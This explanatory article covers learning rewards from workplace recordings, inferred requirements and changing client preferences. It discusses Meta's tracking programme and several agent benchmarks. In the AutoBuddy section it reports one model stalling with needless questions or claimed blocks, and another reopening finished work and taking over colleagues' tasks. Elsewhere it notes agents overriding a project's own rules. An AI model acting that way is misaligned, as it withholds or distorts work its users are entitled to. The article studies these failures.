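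The software collected more than employees first understood. In May, Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling reported that it covered more than 200 apps and websites and captured emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to US staff. One employee analysed the log files with Anthropic's Claude and found that they also contained code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted. She wrote that Meta could use the logs to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called her conclusions fundamentally inaccurate but declined to answer questions about her specific claims.

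Meta and the employee were describing very different skills. Meta meant selecting "Vietnam" from a menu, and the employee meant choosing the right market estimate for the memo on water filters.

WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme in May. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended it by saying that models learn from watching smart people, and that Meta's employees are on average considerably smarter than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes and let some of them request exemptions, according to a memo described in Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026).

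The recordings then leaked inside the company. Meta discovered the problem on June 18, and its first fix failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. An internal notice seen by WIRED said the exposure affected 45,000 database tables, whose contents included private conversations and performance data. On June 22, Meta announced that it was pausing the program. It said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly, and Bosworth later explained that a researcher had put the data in the wrong place.

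The programme was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on it, so the programme provides no evidence on how well such recordings work.

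Meta does say it has improved a model with feedback that employees gave deliberately. The Information reports that the company asked thousands of engineers to use its coding agent, MetaCode, and to submit a correction when it got something wrong. Maher Saba, a vice president, said this had already improved Muse Spark 1.1's coding abilities, but gave no figures. The approach has an advantage over logging keystrokes because an engineer who submits a correction has already identified the mistake.

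### From clicks to a reward

Suppose an analyst working on the water-filter memo opens three industry reports, copies a market figure from one, deletes it and pastes in a figure from another. A developer could use this recording in at least three ways:

- train a model to imitate the analyst's actions;
- infer the goal behind them, perhaps finding a figure that the client's bank will accept;
- turn that goal into a criterion, such as "the memo gives a source for the market's size", and have a judge grade drafts against it.

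Imitation is the simplest way to use these recordings, but it needs varied examples. In an interview described in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth gave this as a second reason for the programme's troubles. He said that many copies of the same action in effect count as one example. A thousand recordings of people choosing "Vietnam" from the same menu would teach a model little more than the first few would.

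Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested a form of imitation in *Learning Next-Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. They labelled more than 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people, then used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict what each person would do next. The model reasons about the user's recent activity, looks up its reasoning about similar past moments, and writes a prediction. A judge rates how closely the prediction matches what the person did, from 0 to 1. The judge gave 17.1% of the predictions a score of 0.5 or higher, and 26% of those the model was most confident about. The low rate partly reflects the difficulty of the task, since a person using a phone could do thousands of different things next.

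But predicting what someone will do is different from doing the job well. If the analyst often forgets to check market figures, a model earns a high score by predicting that the analyst won't check them. An agent that acted on this prediction would skip the check too.

A model that infers a worker's goal from a recording doesn't have to copy every mistake, and it can reach the goal in a different way. For example, a worker might open three reports to find a well-sourced figure. The model doesn't need to open the same reports in the same order if it can find such a figure faster.

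### Guessing what a user is trying to do

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such guesses from screenshots and other records. A language model reads each new observation and writes short statements about the user, each with a confidence score. It then retrieves related earlier statements and revises them if the new evidence supports or contradicts them. In one example, the user stalls on several edits to a draft and then switches to reading related work, and the system infers that the user is struggling with a collaborator's feedback.

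To test the statements, the team built these models from the emails of 18 people and asked those people to judge the statements. They rated about 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score. However, emails often state their purpose in words, unlike a series of clicks. The team also built an assistant that uses the statements to decide what help to offer. Five people ran it on their own computers for five days, and it found and carried out some useful tasks they hadn't thought to request. Five people are too few to show how often this would happen in an office.

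The system in *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) observes what someone is working on and writes an objective for that moment, such as clarifying the research contribution in an abstract. The objective guides a model in generating help, which might be an answer or a small custom-built tool, and serves as the standard for judging the output. It is much like a rubric that a model writes for a single occasion, except that the model has seen the work in progress as well as the request.

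In experiments with 14 and 205 people who brought their own tasks, the system's outputs beat those of an ordinary language model in 66% to 86% of comparisons. In sessions with another 17 people, the system produced different tools for each person. These are good results, judged by the people whose objectives the system was guessing. They show that people often preferred the help when they saw it, but not whether their documents turned out better.

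Both systems use their guesses to guide a model that has already been trained. Using them as a reward is a further step. Suppose a system is 70% confident that the analyst wants a better source for the market figure and 30% confident that the analyst wants a shorter memo. It could score each draft on both and weight the scores by those probabilities:

| Draft | Score for sourcing | Score for brevity | Reward |
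|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a source and a paragraph explaining it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 |
| Cuts the section to two lines | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48 |

Training would favor the first draft. If the analyst wanted a shorter memo, the model would learn the wrong preference, whereas a user could just close an unhelpful suggestion. A system that shows its guess in a sentence at least lets the analyst correct it before training.

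### A skipped check

More recordings will not always improve the guess. Suppose the analyst checks the market figure against a second source for seven memos out of ten. The analyst may think the check is unimportant for the other three, or may always want to do it but forget 30% of the time. The first explanation suggests a reward for skipping the check in similar memos, and the second suggests a reward for always including it. Both predict a skip rate of 30%, so seeing 300 skips in 1,000 memos would not change their relative probabilities.

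Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included):

p(R) = behaviour

Observation reveals only the right-hand side. For any R at all, some planner produces exactly the behaviour observed, so even a complete record of what the analyst would do in every possible situation can't determine what the analyst wants. All of these explanations fit the same recording:

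| What the analyst wants | How the analyst chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly what they did, skipped checks included | Perfectly |
| The opposite of everything they did | Always picks the worst option |
| Anything whatsoever | Acts in a fixed way, regardless of what they want |
| Accurate memos | Usually well, but sometimes forgets |

The last explanation is the sensible one, but the second part of the proof shows that we can't identify it by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and adding "and this is exactly what the person wanted" takes only a few more lines. The absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest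 possible one, and a realistic account of human forgetfulness could easily be longer than any of them.

The result is correct, but it only rules out learning what people want from their behaviour without any assumptions about how they err. Researchers can make such assumptions, so the result is less discouraging in practice than it sounds. People routinely infer each other's wishes because they share assumptions about how others think. Under the formula from Jeon and colleagues, people choose better options more often than worse ones, which excludes an analyst who always picks the worst.

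In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used simple simulated worlds to try to learn an agent's biases together with its goals. They needed either some tasks where the goal was already known or an assumption that the agent was close to optimal. An office could meet the first requirement by having experts label the right decision on a few documents. The recordings would then show where people departed from those decisions.

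One plausible assumption about the skipped check is that people forget more when they are rushed. Suppose 80% of forgotten checks happen on deadline days, compared with 40% of deliberate skips. If forgetting and deliberate skipping start out equally likely, and all three of the analyst's skips fell on deadline days, the odds in favor of forgetting are 0.8³ to 0.4³, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of about 89%. The assumption could be wrong, because an analyst with an hour left might decide that the check isn't worth the time.

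Asking the analyst is often easier than developing a better theory of forgetting. The software could ask, "Did you mean to skip the second source?" If the analyst gives the true reason 90% of the time, the reply "No, I forgot" multiplies the odds that they forgot by nine, making forgetting about 99% likely. A company that trusts its analysts to write memos for clients can probably trust their answers too, although an answer is also behaviour, and an analyst who always did the opposite of what they wanted would answer falsely.

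### Work that the recording leaves out

The check may also be missing because the analyst phoned a distributor in Hanoi to confirm the figure. A phone call, like an exception approved in a hallway, leaves no record unless somebody types one.

People who know software is recording them have more reason to do some of their work where it won't be recorded. When Meta's employees worried about the software observing Gmail, Bosworth suggested that they avoid checking personal email on their work computers. This is reasonable advice for private messages, but people may apply the same caution to their work. A manager may raise doubts about a colleague's analysis in person instead of in a message, and the recording then shows the draft changing but not why.

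Opt-outs have a similar effect. Bosworth said Meta expanded them partly because variety mattered more than volume. That makes sense if the people who pause the software do much the same work as everyone else. If lawyers and personnel managers pause it most, the remaining recordings become less varied and lose many of the tasks that depend most on judgment. Privacy filters can cause the same problem, since a filter that removes every mention of a client's finances would also remove the reason the client's bank needs to see the memo.

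These losses don't justify recording everyone without their agreement. The recordings at Meta also included people who had never had the software installed but had sent a message to a US colleague. Paul and Sterling report that Meta separated the data from employees' identities and so could not look up or delete any one person's data. European law requires companies to be able to do so. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told them that feeding a work chat into an AI model is also incompatible with the purpose for which the company collected it. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor, told Reuters that European law would probably prohibit such monitoring altogether. According to Ifeoma Ajunwa of Yale, US federal law sets no limit on it.

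The system built by Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues gives the user more control. It tries to filter out observations the user would not expect it to keep, and it can run on open models, so in principle the recordings can stay on hardware the user controls. An analyst could then keep the screenshots private and share only one approved sentence with the employer, such as "always check the market figure against a second source". The employer would learn much less about how the analyst works, but would have a criterion the analyst had agreed to.

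## Requests that leave out what the task requires

A client who asks for a memo on selling water filters in Vietnam will rarely add that the analyst should check the market figure against a second source. Clients leave out requirements either because they take them for granted or because they don't know about them. In both cases, a model that follows the request exactly can fail, and a reward based only on the request may not reflect the failure.

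### Stated, inferred and true requirements

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a benchmark for this kind of failure in software and research work. In the paper's main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells an AI agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the shop's logs show that when a payment times out, the charge has usually gone through and only the response was lost. A module that simply pays again will charge those customers twice.

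The paper distinguishes three sets of requirements:

- The stated requirements are what the owner asks for: customers can retry a payment.
- The true requirements are what the finished work has to satisfy: the order goes through, and the shop charges for it exactly once.
- The inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, which it can revise as it reads the logs.

The specification gap is the difference between a task's stated requirements and its true ones. The agent can find and meet the unstated requirements by investigating before it delivers the work. Otherwise, the owner has to address them later, after customers complain.

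Liu and colleagues define the outcome of a piece of work as a product:

U = r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ

Each r is 1 if the work meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't, so U is 1 only when the work meets all of them. A module that retries perfectly but charges twice scores 1 · 0 = 0.

The team read 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. Users added useful requirements later in those sessions, and an agent could have inferred 52% of these from the evidence available by then. That evidence included error messages from during the session, so an agent could not have known all of these requirements at the start.

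### A user who learns from the damage

TiGanEval contains 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements that a program can check. The agent can work out all five from the project's code, records or experiments. The owner's first message covers none of them in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

A language model plays the owner. The owner doesn't know the missing requirements either, so the agent can't get them by asking. After each submission, the program checks the work and shows the owner one visible consequence of the most important failure, such as an order charged twice. The owner then writes a new message about what went wrong. The agent gets up to four submissions.

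The team compared three conditions. A "literal" agent was told to do only what the owner explicitly requested. A "partial" agent got the same first message but was told to treat it as evidence and investigate the project. A "full" agent got the complete specification and could submit only once. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the work met all five requirements, for five of the eight frontier models tested.

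| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, fourth submission | Full, only submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |

On the first submission, the eight models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Even after four submissions with the partial instruction, no model matched its own first-submission rate with the full one.

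The size of the drop depends on how much the benchmark leaves out. Its owners never state more than two of the five requirements, whereas 44% of the real sessions began with a complete instruction, so the drop is probably much smaller for coding agents in everyday use. The test also didn't include any Claude or Gemini models. Still, the results are strong evidence that a model can fail to find out what a task requires even when it is able to do the task.

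Treating the message as evidence helped. At the first submission, partial agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the individual requirements than literal agents. An ordinary agent might gain less, because the literal agents were forbidden to infer anything.

### Why complaints and plans did not close the gap

A complaint describes one consequence of breaking a rule, and the agent has to work out the rule from it. The models fixed 45% of the reported failures by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. They had not fixed the other 40% by then, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when the full specification stated them.

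One task was a nightly check for unplanned changes to a company's computer settings. The owner complained that the same problem kept appearing as several open entries. GPT-5.6-Luna adopted the project's own rules for identifying entries, which also corrected how entries closed and reopened, which the owner had never mentioned. It went from meeting one requirement to meeting all five. GPT-5.6-Sol removed the duplicates the owner had reported, but another problem caused by the same rule then appeared. It later resubmitted unchanged work twice and never met more than two requirements.

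After four submissions, the frontier models reached 87% of their full-specification score on software tasks but only 57% on research tasks. An agent can often see that software breaks an unstated rule by running it, but a research plan with the wrong control group or measurement range runs without error. The Vietnam memo is more like a research task in this respect.

Making the agent plan first didn't help either. Liu and colleagues gave three models a read-only phase to investigate and write a plan before changing anything. The success rate stayed the same for one model and fell for the other two. GPT-5.6-Luna met 45.9% of the requirements with a plan, barely above its average of 44.7% across three runs without one. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

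The team also assigned a main cause to each of 100 failed attempts by partial agents. The last column gives invented equivalents for the memo.

| What went wrong | Share | What it might look like in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Used its own rule instead of the project's | 25% | Defines the market its usual way, although the client's files define it differently |
| Saw a violation in its own test but didn't fix it | 21% | Finds that two tables disagree and leaves them |
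| Fixed only the reported example | 11% | Adds a source to the one figure the client questioned |
| Followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10% | Repeats the client's outdated tariff rate |
| Never ran the check that would have settled the question | 5% | Doesn't recalculate profits with the tariff included |
| Broke something that had worked | 4% | Deletes a source while shortening a section |
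| Got stuck, for example by repeating the same action | 24% | Rereads the same report until it runs out of space |

Small open models made 14 of the 24 attempts in the last row. Most of the other failures were errors in using evidence, often evidence the agent had already seen.

These conditions are easier than those in office work. Every missing requirement has a definite answer, the evidence is in the project folder, and human reviewers confirmed that an agent could infer the answer. Nobody has confirmed this for the memo, and the memo's two consulting partners disagree on whether it needs a model of the market's size.

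### Clues spread across phones, files and messages

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on everyday requests in simulated iPhones, without letting them ask questions. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to combine the left and right channels and correct a volume balance that favors one ear. Other scenarios involve sensitive information, irreversible actions or a user's disability.

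GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models tested. It met 72.7% of the criteria on average, but met all of them in only 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. These figures don't estimate how often agents fail in daily use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and another passed. The models also all date from 2025. Agents often failed because they acted without looking for context, even though each simulated phone had only three to five apps or settings to inspect.

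*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months at a company, with email, chat, calendars, files and business records that agree with each other. The agent gets no request. It searches one employee's workspace for unfinished tasks, lists them, and then carries out those that are real. A program checks what changed. For example, an email counts only if it reached the right people.

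In one example, an engineer has to choose among three AI training runs. Run B has the best result, but it used more data than the others, and the lab has a rule against comparing runs trained on different data. An agent that sees the results but doesn't know the rule will pick the wrong run.

The Microsoft team tested 17 models on 120 tasks, three times each. The overall score is the average credit per task, and tasks the agent never found count as zero.

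| Model | Share of real tasks found | Share of proposed tasks that were real | Score on tasks found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 91% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94% | 61% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.23 |

GPT-6.1 Sol found almost everything but ended 41% of its attempts by asking a question or reporting that it was blocked, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of its questions were unnecessary. It asked for more material in every attempt at three tasks about a list of risks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed the same tasks perfectly in all nine of its attempts.

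Across all the models, 60% of the proposed tasks that weren't real were requests somebody had already answered, and 28% belonged to a colleague. Grok 4.7 was especially likely to reopen finished work, but this didn't lower its overall score, which counts only the real tasks. Using that score as a training reward would therefore be a mistake, because an agent working from an analyst's mailbox could redo last month's tariff table and take over a colleague's client without lowering its score.

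### Knowing when to ask

Some requirements aren't in any file. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of critical information in each of 300 software and database tasks. One task asks for the number of quick pit stops in a set of races without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answers only those about the removed or obscured information.

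The main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision P (the share of questions that were relevant) with recall R (the share of gaps that the questions resolved):

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant, resolving four of the five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is about 15%, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything.

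Four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. On software tasks, the best model solved about a tenth. The GPT models rarely asked, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on database tasks, but its questions were often too broad.

Asking all the questions before starting doesn't work well either. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Similarly, an analyst may not notice that the client left out its shipping costs until they start estimating profit.

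Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between software and databases. This suggests that a model can learn to recognize missing information in general. But the reward requires a list of what is missing, which somebody would have to write for every memo. Every task in the benchmark also leaves out necessary information, so a model trained only on such tasks might learn to ask questions even when a request is complete.

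HiL-Bench penalizes a model for guessing, while AutoBuddy penalizes it for stopping to ask. A model trained with a reward that simply encouraged or discouraged questions would do badly on one of them. Cursor's Composer model has also used questions to avoid a penalty.

### How far to read past the request

Liu and colleagues want agents to treat instructions as evidence and to satisfy requirements the user isn't yet aware of. OpenAI accepts part of this in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which announced a new version of its public guidelines for model behavior. OpenAI wants models to look beyond specific instructions to what people intend and value, but still treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. A new part of the guidelines explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what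 someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, distinguishes between a person's immediate desires, final goals and background standards. The client's immediate desire is a ten-page memo, the final goal is a sound decision about Vietnam, and the background standards might include a source for every figure.

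Both companies therefore reject literalism. They are surely right about the payment module, because any shop owner would want the agent to prevent double charges.

The opposite risk is that an agent presumes too much. It might decide that the client would be better off in Thailand and write about Thailand instead. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's guidelines warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat a decision it predicts the user will eventually make as one the user has already made.

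OpenAI's earlier post *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason that concerns more than the individual user. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a very large number of people.

TiGanEval contains little evidence about this risk. It includes only requirements that any reasonable owner would need, so an agent that correctly inferred more could never go against the owner's wishes. Even so, the most common failure was an agent substituting its own rule for the project's. Telling a model to look past the instruction may make this failure more likely, but all the audited agents had been told to do so, so there is no comparison group.

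Whether the agent asks or guesses should depend on how likely it is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the agent finds an old email in which a director complains about joint ventures, and is 80% sure the client doesn't want one. If a wrong guess means ten hours of rewriting, guessing adds an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours of work, so it's better to ask a question that takes the client six minutes to answer. But if the agent is equally unsure whether the client wants a table in alphabetical order, and changing it would take a minute, it should choose without asking.

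Cases are harder when the consequences are unclear or the user would resent a clarifying question. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's guidelines have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so a model can't learn from them what to do when those reasons conflict. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new version of the guidelines, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report.

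### What a rubric written from the request would reward

A rubric based only on the request misses the requirements the request leaves out, just as the literal agent does. In TiGanEval, the first message covers an average of 0.72 of a possible five requirements (0.39 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.11 × 2), so a rubric that restated it would check about a seventh of them. A good rubric writer would guess some of the rest, since experienced programmers know to worry about double charges, but nobody can guess a particular company's rules from experience alone.

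Such a rubric can even penalize better work. Suppose a manager at the water-filter company asks for a memo comparing a joint venture with exporting, unaware that the board has ruled out joint ventures. The minutes of the board meeting are in the shared folder. One memo makes the comparison, while another reports the board's decision and analyzes only exporting.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo that makes the comparison | Memo that reports the board's decision |
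|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to enter Vietnam | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compares a joint venture with exporting | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives the tariff rates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If these were the only two attempts, the average reward would be 0.85, and training would make the model less likely to act on the minutes.

The person or model writing the rubric therefore needs access to the files the agent can read. TiGanEval suggests a further rule that each unstated requirement must come with a record or experiment from which the agent could have learned it. Otherwise, a rubric could reward lucky guesses and teach a model to invent details, as models learned to do when Jeong's team trained them on clinicians' unsupported edits. Liu and colleagues built software that converts fully specified tasks into ones with gaps the agent can discover. They propose using it to produce training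 data but haven't yet trained a model that way.

If no file records the board's decision against joint ventures, the rubric can give credit for asking whether the client would consider one. If the decision is in the minutes, the rubric should give credit for citing them, not just for leaving joint ventures out, so that the manager can check whether the board has since changed its mind.

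## Instructions that change and stakeholders who disagree

The board might decide halfway through work on the memo to consider joint ventures after all. A reward based on the old minutes would then penalize a model for following the board's current decision. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, built a simulator in which the person who commissions a project can change priorities while AI agents are working on it.

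### A client who changes priorities

Masters and colleagues work at DeepFlow, a London company. Their Manager Agent is a language model that runs a project. It breaks the goal into tasks, assigns them to AI workers and simulated human ones, follows their progress and reports to the client. The researchers treat the project as a game in which each participant sees only part of what is going on. At any moment, the state of the game is

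s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩

G is the network of tasks, including which ones have to wait for others. W is the set of workers, C their messages, and X the documents and other work produced so far. U is the set of weights the client places on goals such as speed, cost and quality. The manager may not be able to see these weights, which can change from one step to the next. Since the manager's reward depends on U, the same work can earn a large reward early on and a small one later.

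The simulator has 20 workflows, such as negotiating a contract, recalling a product and preparing a company for a stock market listing. In the workflows with changing preferences, the client usually cares most about speed at first, then quality from around step 35 of 100, then compliance from around step 70. Workers also join and leave partway through.

Masters and colleagues used five measures. Preference alignment is a weighted sum of the scores for the client's goals. Goal achievement is the points earned for 10 to 25 deliverables, with more points for the critical ones. Constraint adherence drops to zero if the manager breaks a hard rule. The other two are communication with the client and the simulated hours the project took. The table shows two of these measures for three managers, all running on GPT-5.

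| Manager | Goal achievement | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a random type of action at each step | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasons about the project before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns every task at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that assigned everything at the start scored highest on goal achievement, even though it couldn't respond to later changes. Goal achievement is therefore a poor measure of whether a manager keeps up with its client. Preference alignment is more relevant, and it stayed low to moderate. GPT-5 achieved more of the goals than the older GPT-4.1, but its preference alignment was about the same. The researchers conclude that better reasoning didn't improve adaptation to preferences. But they don't report runs with fixed priorities, so it's unclear how much the changes lowered the scores. Newer models might also do better.

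Anyone who stores feedback should save the separate scores, so that they can recalculate the weighted total if the client changes the weights. Suppose a quick draft of the memo scores 0.9 for speed, 0.5 for quality and 0.3 for compliance. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its total is 0.72. If the client swaps the weights on speed and compliance, the total falls to 0.42, which a company that saved only the 0.72 couldn't calculate.

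### What to do with old feedback

How much of the old feedback remains useful depends on why the client's instructions changed.

A client may change an instruction because they have learned something new. Suppose the government raises the tariff on filters from 5% to 8%. Earlier comments about sources and layout still apply, so the company should keep them. The tariff criterion should use the new rate, but only for drafts written after the announcement.

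The client's priorities may have shifted. For example, a bank may now be reviewing the memo, which makes sources more important than brevity. An earlier verdict that a figure has no source is still true, so the company can keep it and give sourcing more weight. The company should discount earlier overall ratings, because a client who gave a short draft 9 out of 10 was partly rating its length.

If a new director has taken over, the company should discard the former director's personal tastes unless the new one shares them. It should keep the bank's demand for sources and the board's decision on joint ventures, which apply whoever is in charge.

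Here is how one rubric might change over six weeks:

| Criterion | 2 March | 16 March: tariff rises | 30 March: bank will review | 13 April: new director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit estimate uses the current tariff | 3 (at 5%) | 3 (at 8%) | 3 (at 8%) | 3 (at 8%) |
| Every market figure has a source | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| No more than five pages | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommendation in the first line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
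| Includes a model of the market's size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a four-page draft from 9 March opens with its recommendation and uses the 5% tariff, but has no sources and no market model. It earned 8 of the 10 points at the time, but would earn 1 under the April rubric. If the company wants to reuse the draft to train a model for the new director, a fairer score is 4, calculated with the April weights and the tariff that applied in early March.

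Letting all feedback fade with age would be simpler, but it could give outdated remarks more weight than decisions that still apply. If feedback lost half its weight every 30 days, the board's three-month-old decision on joint ventures would count for an eighth, while the former director's remark about layout from last week would still count for 85%. Software that records the reason for each change can avoid this.

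### Standards that change during grading

People also revise their criteria when nothing about the project has changed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use their tool, EvalGen, to set up automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, and the practitioners graded some of the model's outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The tool then searched for checks that agreed with those grades.

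Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. The researchers call this criteria drift. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

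When people's criteria change as they grade, their early and late grades follow different rules. A company that trained on both together would reward a feature in some examples and penalize it in others. It would do better to have people regrade the early examples once their criteria settle. Several participants went back and changed their grades.

The study was small and no session lasted much longer than an hour, so it doesn't show how long the drift continues. It also doesn't show that the later criteria were better. A participant who relaxed "all" to "most" may have thought harder about the task, or just got used to the model's output. Similarly, a client who sees enough memos without sources could stop asking for sources.

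### Wishes that form during the work

Sometimes a client has no criteria to revise yet. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that clarifying questions often fail because people don't know what they want until they see some options. They trained models to help such people, using a simulated user whose wishes form a tree. For example, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". The user starts with only the vaguest wishes and can't express a more specific one until the model asks about it directly, shows an example of it, or gets close often enough.

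The reward for each reply is the number of wishes it helps the user discover, minus a penalty for length:

R = |Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ| − min(λ · max(0, tokens − τ), 1)

Iₜ is the set of wishes the user has discovered by turn t. The length penalty starts when a reply exceeds τ tokens, grows by λ per token and never exceeds 1. If a reply shows the client two sample openings for the memo, the client discovers two wishes and the length penalty is 0.5, the reward is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

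In creative writing, the trained Qwen3-8B had a discovery score of 45.2, compared with 39.0 for the same model when it was only prompted to help users explore. Training did not improve Llama 3.1 on technical writing. Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model, a difference of one person with about 25 people per model.

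*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) hides a complete request behind a vague one. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters.) In one example, a simulated user says "I need something to keep him busy" and the hidden request is for a toy excavator. The model can talk to the user for up to 15 turns. The researchers then check which of 15 similar requests the model rates most likely.

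Across 14 models, the model's top choice was right 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for the professional tasks in GDPval and 32% for command-line tasks. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. In a smaller test with five products and more specific requests, people got 48% right and the best model got 37%. People did better because of the questions they asked. When models read the people's conversations instead of their own, their median accuracy rose from 25% to 49.5%.

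Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward that rises with the rank of the right request and falls slightly with each turn. Its accuracy on shopping rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, and the share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53% to 19%. The second result may be more useful, because a model that isn't overconfident can ask another question before writing ten pages.

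Both rewards assume the user's final goal is fixed. If the client discovered halfway through that Thailand was a better market, a simulator built around a memo on Vietnam would still reward the model for leading the client back to Vietnam. Kim and colleagues found a real reversal in only 4 of their 75 conversations, but the participants spent about 15 minutes on a piece of creative writing. A client who works with a board and a bank over several weeks has more reasons to change course.

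### When two people want different things

Masters and colleagues' formula has a single set of client weights, but the memo has to satisfy both the partner who wants two pages and the partner who wants a full model of the market. Suppose each partner scores drafts with their own rubric and accepts any draft that gets at least 0.7.

| Draft | First partner | Second partner | Average | Who accepts it |
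|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pages, no market model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | First partner |
| Twelve pages with a full model | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Second partner |
| Six pages with a rough model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Nobody |
| Two pages, with the full model in a separate file | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | Both |

If the model produces only the first three drafts, their mean reward is about 0.57, and only the six-page draft scores above that. Training therefore makes that draft more likely, even though neither partner accepts it. Using the lower of the two partners' scores as the reward would also favor it. Rewarding only drafts that both partners accept would avoid this, but all three drafts would then score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

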